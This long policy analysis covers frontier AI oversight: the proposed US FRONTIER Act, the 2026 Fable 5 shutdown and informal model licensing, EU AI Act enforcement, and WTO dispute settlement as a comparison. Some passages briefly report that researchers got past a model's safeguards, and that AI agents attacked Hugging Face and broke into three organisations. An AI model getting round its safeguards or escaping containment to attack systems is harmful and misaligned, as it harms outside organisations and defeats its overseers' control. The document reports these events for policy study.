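The bill would make published safety commitments binding, as SB 53 does, and add an annual check on whether developers keep them. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day. In the earlier example, OpenAI gained $11.5 million by skipping three weeks of tests. If that violation lasted 21 days, the maximum fine would be $21 million, enough to deter the company if the chance of detection were above 55 percent.

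The verifier has a harder task than the auditor, since it must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, because there is no agreed unit for measuring either one.

If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts at most 90 days, and the secretary needs a new finding to renew it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington. Breaking an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

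Under the bill, only the commerce secretary could order an emergency suspension, and no other federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who opted in could seek penalties when a developer broke its framework. This division seems sensible because contradictory orders about whether a model may run would be unworkable.

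Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Capitol Releases quotes qualified praise from outside groups. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI, liked the auditing provisions but wanted further changes. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the bill "meaningfully better" than the same sponsors' earlier draft.

The bill has not become law. The House sent it to committee in July, and in November Trahan announced a rewrite that would leave stronger state laws in force. The full text of that version was still unpublished at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

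Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would still need Republican votes. Crowell &amp; Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

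### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that it could not lawfully have done so without statutory authority.

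Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, its most advanced public model, and Mythos 5, a restricted counterpart. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* gives both sides' accounts.

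The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other available models could perform the same tasks and that defenders routinely did them. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported that view in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders cannot tell whether it knew of a danger that the cybersecurity leaders did not.

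According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the department required export licences in an unpublished letter, and nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A second letter on 26 June gave some "trusted partners" access. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

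The episode showed that the government can stop a hosted model within hours, far faster than any arbitrator or court acted in the earlier cases. It could not do the same to a model whose weights people had already downloaded. Foreign customers also noticed how easily Washington could cut them off. At a summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that such an off switch would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that relied on them.

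### A licence in practice

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a general release but limited it at the White House's request, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

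The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the National Security Agency leads the group behind the framework, and that the group works without published criteria or fixed timelines. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

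The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events together amount to licensing, in which a company needs permission before it may act. No rule required OpenAI to ask for permission, but it had just watched the government shut down a rival's models, and it then limited its release when asked and waited for approval. The think tank concludes that the system is voluntary in name only. Three days after the GPT-5.6 announcement, Lee (2026) used the same description in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who may read it.

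The description fits those weeks, but two interventions are weak evidence of a permanent system. The government might have treated both models as exceptional, and a company can have its own reasons to cooperate. Still, the informality weakens a developer's position, because a company can challenge a formal refusal in court, but a judge has little to review once the company has accepted an informal request.

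### Politicians and the testing centre

Whoever controls releases can use that power for other purposes. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that an administration could demand concessions from a developer that cannot earn revenue from a model until the government approves it. The Center for American Progress imagines the Republican National Committee getting a new model before an election while the Democratic National Committee has to wait. Both examples are hypothetical, but two real disputes make the concern more concrete.

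Leadership has turned over at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and the administration replaced one director over past work at Anthropic. A government may reasonably worry that an official will favour a former employer, but the administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so the removal could equally have been meant to punish the company or warn the centre's staff. A written rule that treated former employees of every developer alike would help to distinguish the two motives.

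That dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label officials usually reserve for foreign adversaries. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department kept its agreement to test Anthropic's models before release.

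In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

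The California ruling is the best evidence of political misuse, because a court reached it after hearing both sides. The appeals ruling is evidence against misuse, but its reasoning could apply to any developer that updates its models. That leaves officials wide discretion over whom to designate. The case also shows a conflict of interest that earlier enforcers did not have. The federal government buys AI for its armed forces, so it may want a developer to abandon a restriction it has promised the public it would keep.

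### Rules that only incumbents can afford

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticized Amodei's November essay. He said that large developers with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers, and that Amodei had not explained how to control the officials who could block a release. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes his criticism.

Some evidence supports the first objection. Anthropic wrote a legislative proposal on model testing and intends to spend substantial sums promoting it. It also helped pass the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Compliance has large fixed costs, which a company that earns billions can more easily afford. A regulator that learned about AI mainly from Anthropic might also mistake Anthropic's methods for the only safe ones.

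The bill's sponsors reply that it covers only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, as Representative Scott Franklin argues in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The thresholds largely support him, since a startup would have to spend $1 billion on AI development before it had to publish a framework or undergo an annual audit. They may even be too lenient on newcomers. A laboratory that spent billions on research but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, although the commerce secretary could still suspend its model in an emergency.

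Amodei's other requests also fit poorly with a plan to protect incumbents. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes any protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. His waiting period would first apply to whichever company had the most capable model, while companies behind it could keep working. These requests don't prove good motives, but the rules would burden Anthropic considerably.

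Le Pogam's second objection is only partly fair. In his June essay, Amodei proposed limiting the blocking power to named risks and asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he did not say what that protection should be.

### Evaluators with ties to the companies

Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for companies that build such models. Amodei names METR as a suitable embedded evaluator, but METR gets its model access from developers, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before he became head of AI safety at the federal testing centre's predecessor in 2024. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to avoid offending it. These connections don't prove leniency, though, and METR has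 written critical reviews of Anthropic.

Working inside the company could add to that pressure on evaluators. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks they supervised, and one person he interviewed had seen supervisors captured within three weeks. The banking precedent Amodei cites therefore supports rotating evaluators between companies before they become too comfortable.

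The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. To get a licence, a verifier would have to disclose its funding and prove its independence from the industry, and it could lose the licence if it stopped being independent. Congress's own auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent.

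But the developer still hires its auditor and its verifier. A verifier would have very few possible clients, so losing one could ruin it. The under secretary could reduce this pressure by assigning verifiers to developers and collecting the fees centrally. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), verifiers would also have broad immunity from lawsuits, and their assessment reports to the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Immunity protects a verifier that reports bad news, but immunity and secrecy together make a lenient verifier hard to detect.

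### Which safeguards answer which dangers

A rule that bars officials from taking a developer's money does not prevent a president from using the blocking power to punish that developer, so the power needs separate protections against political and industry capture.

| Danger | Safeguard | Federal practice in 2026 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating similar models differently | Published criteria | Secret framework | Public definition of catastrophic risk, without capability thresholds |
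| Hiding the real motive for a block | Written reasons | Unpublished letters | Each order states its basis and goes to Congress |
| Using delay to extract concessions | Deadlines | No fixed end date | 45 or 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding |
| Retaliation against a critic | Judicial review | Narrow review of export controls | Quick hearing, then a federal court |
| Dismissing an official over an unwelcome finding | Fixed terms | Administration replaced the testing centre's director | Commerce secretary appoints the under secretary |
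| Favouring a past or future employer | Limits on moving between company and agency | One director removed over past work | Checks on verifiers' staff and leadership |

A regulator can publish its criteria without revealing its tests. De Mooy points out that American export rules long specified how strong encryption had to be to require a licence, while the government's methods of assessing it stayed classified. A regulator could similarly announce which cyber abilities trigger a review and keep the test questions secret. Fixed public thresholds also limit industry capture, because an official cannot quietly overlook a favoured company's result.

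The agency needs to give written reasons for approving a model as well as for blocking one. Reasons for a block help a developer that suspects retaliation, but a captured agency would mostly err by approving dangerous models. If the agency had to publish a short explanation of each approval, rivals and researchers could compare that explanation with how the model later behaved.

If a model could be released whenever the agency missed a deadline, a developer could benefit from supplying evidence late. The review period should therefore start only when the file is complete, and the agency should be able to extend it once if it publishes its reasons.

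Judicial review matters most when officials act out of hostility. The Export Control Reform Act, which the government reportedly invoked against Anthropic, exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court. The FRONTIER Act would provide proper review, but only for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to restrict a model on another ground, such as its possible use by a foreign military.

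Older censorship law offers a stricter standard. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the secretary but leaves it to the developer to start the case. Requiring the government to go to court would prevent a developer from trading its right to a ruling for a quick private deal.

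Fixed terms offer less protection now that *Trump v. Slaughter* has let the president dismiss agency heads at will. Congress could at least require the president to give written reasons before dismissing them, as it does for inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies. But President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without the required notice, and a judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them. Letting state attorneys general bring their own cases offers stronger protection because the president cannot dismiss them.

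Limits on moving between government and AI developers address industry capture directly, but they shrink an already small pool of experts. Barring everyone who had worked for a frontier developer would exclude many of the people best able to find faults in a model. A narrower rule could bar new officials from cases involving a former employer for two years and require them to sell any shares in AI developers. It could also bar officials from joining a developer for a year after they leave, while the government pays their salary.

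## The European Commission's exclusive enforcement power

Amodei wants Congress to let a public agency test frontier models and block dangerous ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, already has similar powers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission alone may enforce those duties, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to do so with document requests, tests, recalls and fines. By early December it had issued no fine under these powers and announced no formal proceedings.

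### Why one body enforces the rules for models

National authorities enforce the EU's AI Act for most AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. For general-purpose models, Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the rules and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. A national regulator that needs action against a model's provider can only ask the Commission to take it. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this combination of national and EU enforcement a hybrid model.

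The official reason for the Commission's exclusive power, given in Recital 162, is to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies". The same model reaches users in all 27 member states, and 27 regulators would otherwise compete for the few people able to test it. This is a good argument for having one well-staffed body, but a weaker one for excluding everyone else, since the law could have let national regulators bring a case whenever the Commission declined to.

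The Commission's exclusive power covers only the Act's rules for models. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, lets people sue over death, injury or property damage caused by defective software.

All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

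### How the Code of Practice links promises to enforcement

These duties are broad, so the Act provides for a voluntary code that explains how to meet them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a developer of the most advanced models writes a safety framework, follows it, and sends the AI Office a report on each model. The developer must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days.

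Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act. A guide by the Future of Life Institute quotes the Commission's promise to focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Companies that refuse to sign must show their compliance in another way, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

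However, the Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking the Code. If a signatory promised to test whether each new model could help make a biological weapon, and then released one without that test, the Commission could treat the broken promise as evidence that the company had failed in its legal duty to evaluate the model. The company could answer that it had evaluated the model by another adequate method.

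California's SB 53 is stricter on this point because it makes it illegal for a developer to violate its own framework. But a Californian developer can reduce its legal risk by promising little, whereas EU law still requires Meta to evaluate its most advanced models even though it did not sign the EU's Code of Practice.

A promise can also become binding during a case. Article 93 lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before ordering anything. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the developer breaks the commitment.

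### Who may complain and who may not

The AI Office can start an investigation on its own initiative. Others have very unequal means of prompting one.

| Who | What they can do | What the Commission must do in response |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that build a product on someone else's model | File a signed complaint with reasons | Hear their views before closing any proceedings that the complaint started |
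| National regulators | Ask the Commission to use its powers, where their own work requires it | The Act sets no deadline |
| The scientific panel | Send a formal alert about a model | Decide within two weeks whether to use its powers |
| People who work with a developer | Report a breach, anonymously if they wish | Keep the information confidential |
| Charities, victims and other members of the public | Nothing, under the rules for models | Nothing |

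Downstream providers, the first group, have the right to complain under Article 89. They know a model better than most outsiders because its developer has to give them technical documentation. But their products depend on that developer. A start-up might hesitate to accuse a company that could raise prices or withdraw access, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) does not accept anonymous complaints.

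It is less clear whether rival developers can complain. The Act's definition of a downstream provider includes a company that builds a product on its own model, so Google might argue that its Gemini app entitles it to complain about OpenAI. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* describes the channel more narrowly, as one for companies whose product contains another provider's model. If the narrower reading is correct, the EU loses the informed complaints from rivals that American advertising review depends on, but it also avoids their tactical complaints.

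Members of the public can use a complaints tool to report AI systems, but it expressly excludes breaches of the rules for models. A watchdog like the Midas Project could still write to the AI Office, which would not have to answer. The Future of Life Institute suggests that a person could complain to a national regulator, which would then ask the Commission to act, but the institute concedes that nobody has yet confirmed this reading of the Act.

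The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts for two-year terms. The panel can issue an alert under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert needs a majority of at least 31 votes. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide how to respond, and it can choose to do nothing. Getting 31 busy academics and engineers to agree may take much longer than those two weeks.

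### From a question to a recall

A case normally begins when the Commission requests documents or other information under Article 91. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines. The Commission can fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information without proving that the model was dangerous.

Where documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if it does not suspect a breach. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted in July, lets the Commission demand the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off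 logging of the testers' activity, which would help keep test questions secret.

These rules allow the Commission to demand more access than any AI developer has given METR. But the Commission would first need a reason to investigate, whereas an embedded evaluator would already be inside the company.

If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that EU product law gives manufacturers. These include at least ten working days to respond before an order, except in urgent cases.

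The July rules also let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds at first sight that the developer has broken the AI Act. The American FRONTIER Act would limit a provisional order to 45 days, but the European rules set no such limit. A developer might ask the EU courts whether the Commission could create this power in procedural rules, since the AI Act does not mention interim measures against models.

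### Fines

Article 101 caps fines at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. A €15 million fine could ruin a small developer with sales of €20 million, although the Commission must keep every fine proportionate. For the largest developers, the cap is hundreds or thousands of times California's maximum for a single violation.

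The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It first sends its preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The developer also gets the documents that the findings cite, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually read the whole file. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission can therefore still fine a developer that has hidden a skipped test for three years.

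### The first four months

The European Commission calls private "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" in a set of published answers, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It reserves formal powers, such as fines, for cases where these dialogues fail. This is a reasonable way to treat companies that cooperate, but it means outsiders cannot see what the AI Office asked for or what it let pass.

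The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

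OpenAI and Anthropic then faced questions about the summer's hacking incidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had broken into three organisations after a testing partner mistakenly left it connected to the internet. The AI Office found that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission had sent each company two requests and received their replies by 24 November.

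Formal proceedings may follow in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's agents ran partly on experimental models, so the company could argue that the Act did not yet apply to them. But Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development as well as from sale. If the exemption applies, the Commission can recall a model that Europeans use but has little power over one that escapes from a laboratory. The word "development" in Article 55 makes more sense if the article covers such escapes, but no court has ruled on this.

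Staffing limits how many such arguments the AI Office can pursue. Soares reports that it had 145 employees in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. That is about one compliance official for each company that received questions in August. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described the expansion as already under way. The office is also building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

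A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus has also increased the AI Office's workload. It gave the office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model and for those in very large online platforms, but left the maximum fine for models unchanged. It also postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The delays do not affect frontier developers' duties.

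### Industry influence on the Code and its enforcers

Developers helped shape the Code that the Commission now measures them against. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and more than a thousand people and organisations contributed. The lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model providers had separate workshops with the drafters, while other participants had far less opportunity to speak. The drafters needed to learn from developers what was technically possible, but developers could use the same meetings to ask for weaker duties, and critics had less chance to reply.

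Developers kept trying to shape the rules after the drafting ended. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that by early September 2026, a month after enforcement began, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were arguing for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight. If the AI Office accepted such standards as proof of compliance, developers would again write many of the criteria used to judge them.

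The EU budget pays for the AI Office, so developers cannot threaten to withhold its income as they could with an industry-funded regulator. The rules for appointing outside experts are also fairly careful. The Commission must first consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract during at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests, and the developer may object, giving reasons.

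None of these links disqualifies an expert automatically. The Commission would weigh METR's agreement with Anthropic, for instance, and it probably needs that flexibility because so few people can do the work. Members of the scientific panel must also be independent of AI providers, but the Commission appoints them. If it wanted fewer alerts, it could choose members in two years' time who are more cautious about issuing them.

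### Pressure from Washington and the Commission's other jobs

Most frontier developers are American, and the US government treats European fines as a trade dispute. After the Commission decided in July 2026 to fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". In December 2025 the State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the United States.

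Such threats matter more because the Commission has other interests. It negotiates trade agreements, proposes laws and promotes European industry, and the commissioners who do so also take its major enforcement decisions together. These jobs can conflict. In September 2025 the Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising business when, according to press reports, the trade commissioner objected and the decision was put on hold. A few days later the Commission imposed a fine of €2.95 billion. The delay was short and the fine large, so the episode is better evidence of political interference than of the Commission giving in. Outsiders would be much less likely to hear about a case that officials quietly dropped.

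The Commission could also be biased in the opposite direction. It wants Europe to rely less on American technology, and Mistral, a French developer, would benefit if its rivals had to withdraw a model. The August requests went to European and Asian companies as well as American ones, which is some evidence against a simple charge of discrimination. A better test will be whether the Commission treats Mistral the same way if it commits a comparable breach.

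Making the AI Office an independent agency would reduce both dangers, because its head could decide cases without a vote by commissioners responsible for trade. Lawyers would need to examine carefully whether the agency could keep the power to fine, because EU case law limits how much discretion the institutions can delegate to agencies.

### Review by the EU courts

Developers can challenge every decision the Commission takes under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out. The EU's judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a developer takes a small risk by contesting one. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision, so a recalled model would stay off the market unless a judge ordered otherwise. This protects the public during the case but could be very expensive for the developer if the Commission was wrong.

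These cases can take more than a decade. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market power. A court annulled the fine in 2022, and the EU's highest court confirmed the annulment in 2024. The courts do not always defer to the Commission, but a frontier model would be obsolete long before such a ruling.

Judicial review also helps developers much more than the public. A developer can sue over a recall, but a person who thinks the Commission should have ordered one will rarely have standing. Courts can therefore correct excessive enforcement more easily than a failure to enforce, whether that failure comes from timidity or regulatory capture.

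### Ireland's data protection bottleneck

Under the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, one authority already leads cross-border cases against a company. This is the regulator in the country where the company has its main European base, which for Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok is Ireland. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98 percent of the 164 significant cases referred to the Irish regulator remained unresolved. The regulator disputed this account, and many complaints ended in settlements, but regulators elsewhere in Europe also complained about the delays.

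The Irish regulator differed from the others in leniency as well as speed. In its WhatsApp case, it proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other national regulators objected, and their joint board made it reconsider. The final fine, in September 2021, was €225 million. Two years later the board ordered Ireland to fine Meta over data transfers to the United States, although the Irish regulator had proposed no fine. Meta was fined €1.2 billion. By January 2026 the Irish regulator had imposed about €4 billion in fines, more than any other in Europe, according to an annual survey by the law firm DLA Piper.

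The Commission has one clear advantage over the Irish regulator because it does not belong to a small country whose jobs and tax revenue depend heavily on the companies it polices. But its two relevant teams are small, and no board of other regulators can overrule it. The Commission must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before an evaluation and inform it of measures, but the Board cannot order the Commission to open a case or raise a fine.

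The EU could add a check on the Commission without letting all 27 member states prosecute separately. If a majority of the AI Board asked for action against a model, the Commission could be required to publish a reasoned decision within a month. The Irish cases suggest that the board should also be able to order a fine when the Commission refuses to act without good reason.

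## World trade disputes before and after the Appellate Body

The European Commission can fine an AI developer because the developer is subject to EU law. No authority has similar power over governments that break a trade agreement. Governments relied on ad hoc panels to settle trade disputes for more than forty years, then set up the permanent Appellate Body in 1995. It has been unable to hear a case since December 2019, and some governments have arranged a substitute among themselves.

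### Panels whose rulings the loser could block

Twenty-three countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947, promising to limit tariffs and not to discriminate between one another's goods. The agreement created no court. From the 1950s a government with a complaint could ask for a panel, usually three or five trade experts, many of them diplomats from countries with no stake in the case. The panel's report became binding only if the member governments adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it. That government could also block any request to retaliate and, until a reform in 1989, the creation of the panel itself.

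Governments blocked rulings less often than these rules would suggest. The World Trade Organization (WTO), GATT's successor, lists 136 dispute reports from the GATT years in its *Reports* database. *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) is the usual starting point for statistics on the period up to 1989. Robert Hudec's research that year showed that governments had refused a panel only once and had adopted the overwhelming majority of reports. Losing governments eventually accepted roughly nine in ten adverse rulings.

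A government that blocked a ruling one year might want a favourable one adopted the next, so it had a reason not to use its veto. But the figures make the system look better than it was. They leave out complaints that governments never brought because they expected a veto, and settlements they accepted for the same reason.

Vetoes became a bigger problem in the 1980s and early 1990s, as the sums in dispute grew. In 1993 and 1994 two panels ruled against European import rules that favoured bananas from former colonies. The European Community blocked both reports, so the Latin American exporters that had won could not enforce either ruling. GATT authorised retaliation only once, in 1952, when it let the Netherlands limit imports of American wheat flour in response to American restrictions on dairy products. The Dutch had proposed a limit of 57,000 tonnes and the other members thought 60,000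 more appropriate, but the Netherlands never applied the limit.

### The reform of 1995

The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened on 1 January 1995 with compulsory jurisdiction, so a member cannot refuse to answer a complaint. Its negotiators also reversed the consensus rule, so the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, must adopt a panel's report unless all members, including the winner, object. A member can delay the creation of a panel by only one meeting. India blocked China's first request for a panel on Indian solar and technology measures in May 2026, and the Dispute Settlement Body created the panel the next month.

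Governments could no longer block a bad ruling, so they created the Appellate Body to hear appeals. It has seven seats with four-year terms, renewable once. Three members hear each appeal. They consider only questions of law and can uphold, modify or reverse the panel's findings. The WTO's *Appellate Body Reports* lists 142 reports.

### Calculating a countermeasure

A government that loses gets a reasonable period to change its policy. If it does not, and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner may ask permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm. If the two sides dispute the amount, arbitrators, normally the original panelists, calculate it.

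Anti-dumping duties are extra tariffs on imports sold below their normal price. Under the Byrd Amendment, an American law passed in 2000, the government gave the money from these duties to the American companies that had supported the case against the imports. Eleven WTO members complained and won. When the United States kept the law, eight of them asked the WTO for permission to retaliate.

The arbitrators could not simply count the payments, because a foreign exporter loses sales only to the extent that the money helps its American competitor undercut it. They used an economic model to estimate that each dollar paid out displaced 72 cents of imports. In August 2004 they set the annual limit for each complainant as

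*limit = 0.72 × latest year's payments from duties on that complainant's goods*

The payments for the EU's first year were about $38.6 million, so the limit was $27.8 million. In May 2005 the EU put an extra duty of 15 percent on a list of American goods chosen to stay within that limit. Congress repealed the law nine months later, but payments from duties on earlier imports continued. The sanction shrank as those payments fell, and by 2018 the EU's limit was about $683,000 and its extra duty was 0.3 percent.

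Complainants who measure their own losses tend to overstate them. After a WTO ruling on the European banana rules in 1997, the United States claimed $520 million a year, and the arbitrators allowed $191.4 million. Antigua claimed $3.4 billion over American restrictions on online gambling and was allowed $21 million. That gap partly reflects a disagreement about which gambling the United States would have had to permit, but Locke's warning about injured parties who punish too harshly seems sound. Antigua's case also shows a weakness of proportionate retaliation. A country of fewer than 100,000 people could do little to the American economy, and for years Antigua did not use its authorisation to retaliate.

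### How the United States emptied the Appellate Body

Under the WTO's rules, Appellate Body rulings were adopted unless every member agreed to reject them, but appointments to the body still required consensus, so any one WTO member could block them. Okim and Akpamgbo (2025), in *The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*, trace the first interventions to the Obama administration. In 2011 it declined to back a second term for Jennifer Hillman, an American, and in 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, citing rulings he had joined. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. The terms of two of the last three Appellate Body members ended in December 2019, leaving too few to hear an appeal (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Arbitration in the WTO*, 2020). The last member left in 2020.

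METI, Japan's trade ministry, lists five American complaints. The Appellate Body's defenders have an answer to each.

| American complaint | Defenders' answer |
|---|---|
| Appeals took longer than the 90 days allowed | Cases had become larger, and the vacancies made delays worse |
| Members finished cases after their terms had expired | A procedural rule had allowed this since 1996, and governments accepted it for years |
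| Reports gave opinions that the dispute did not require | The WTO's rules tell the Appellate Body to address every issue raised on appeal |
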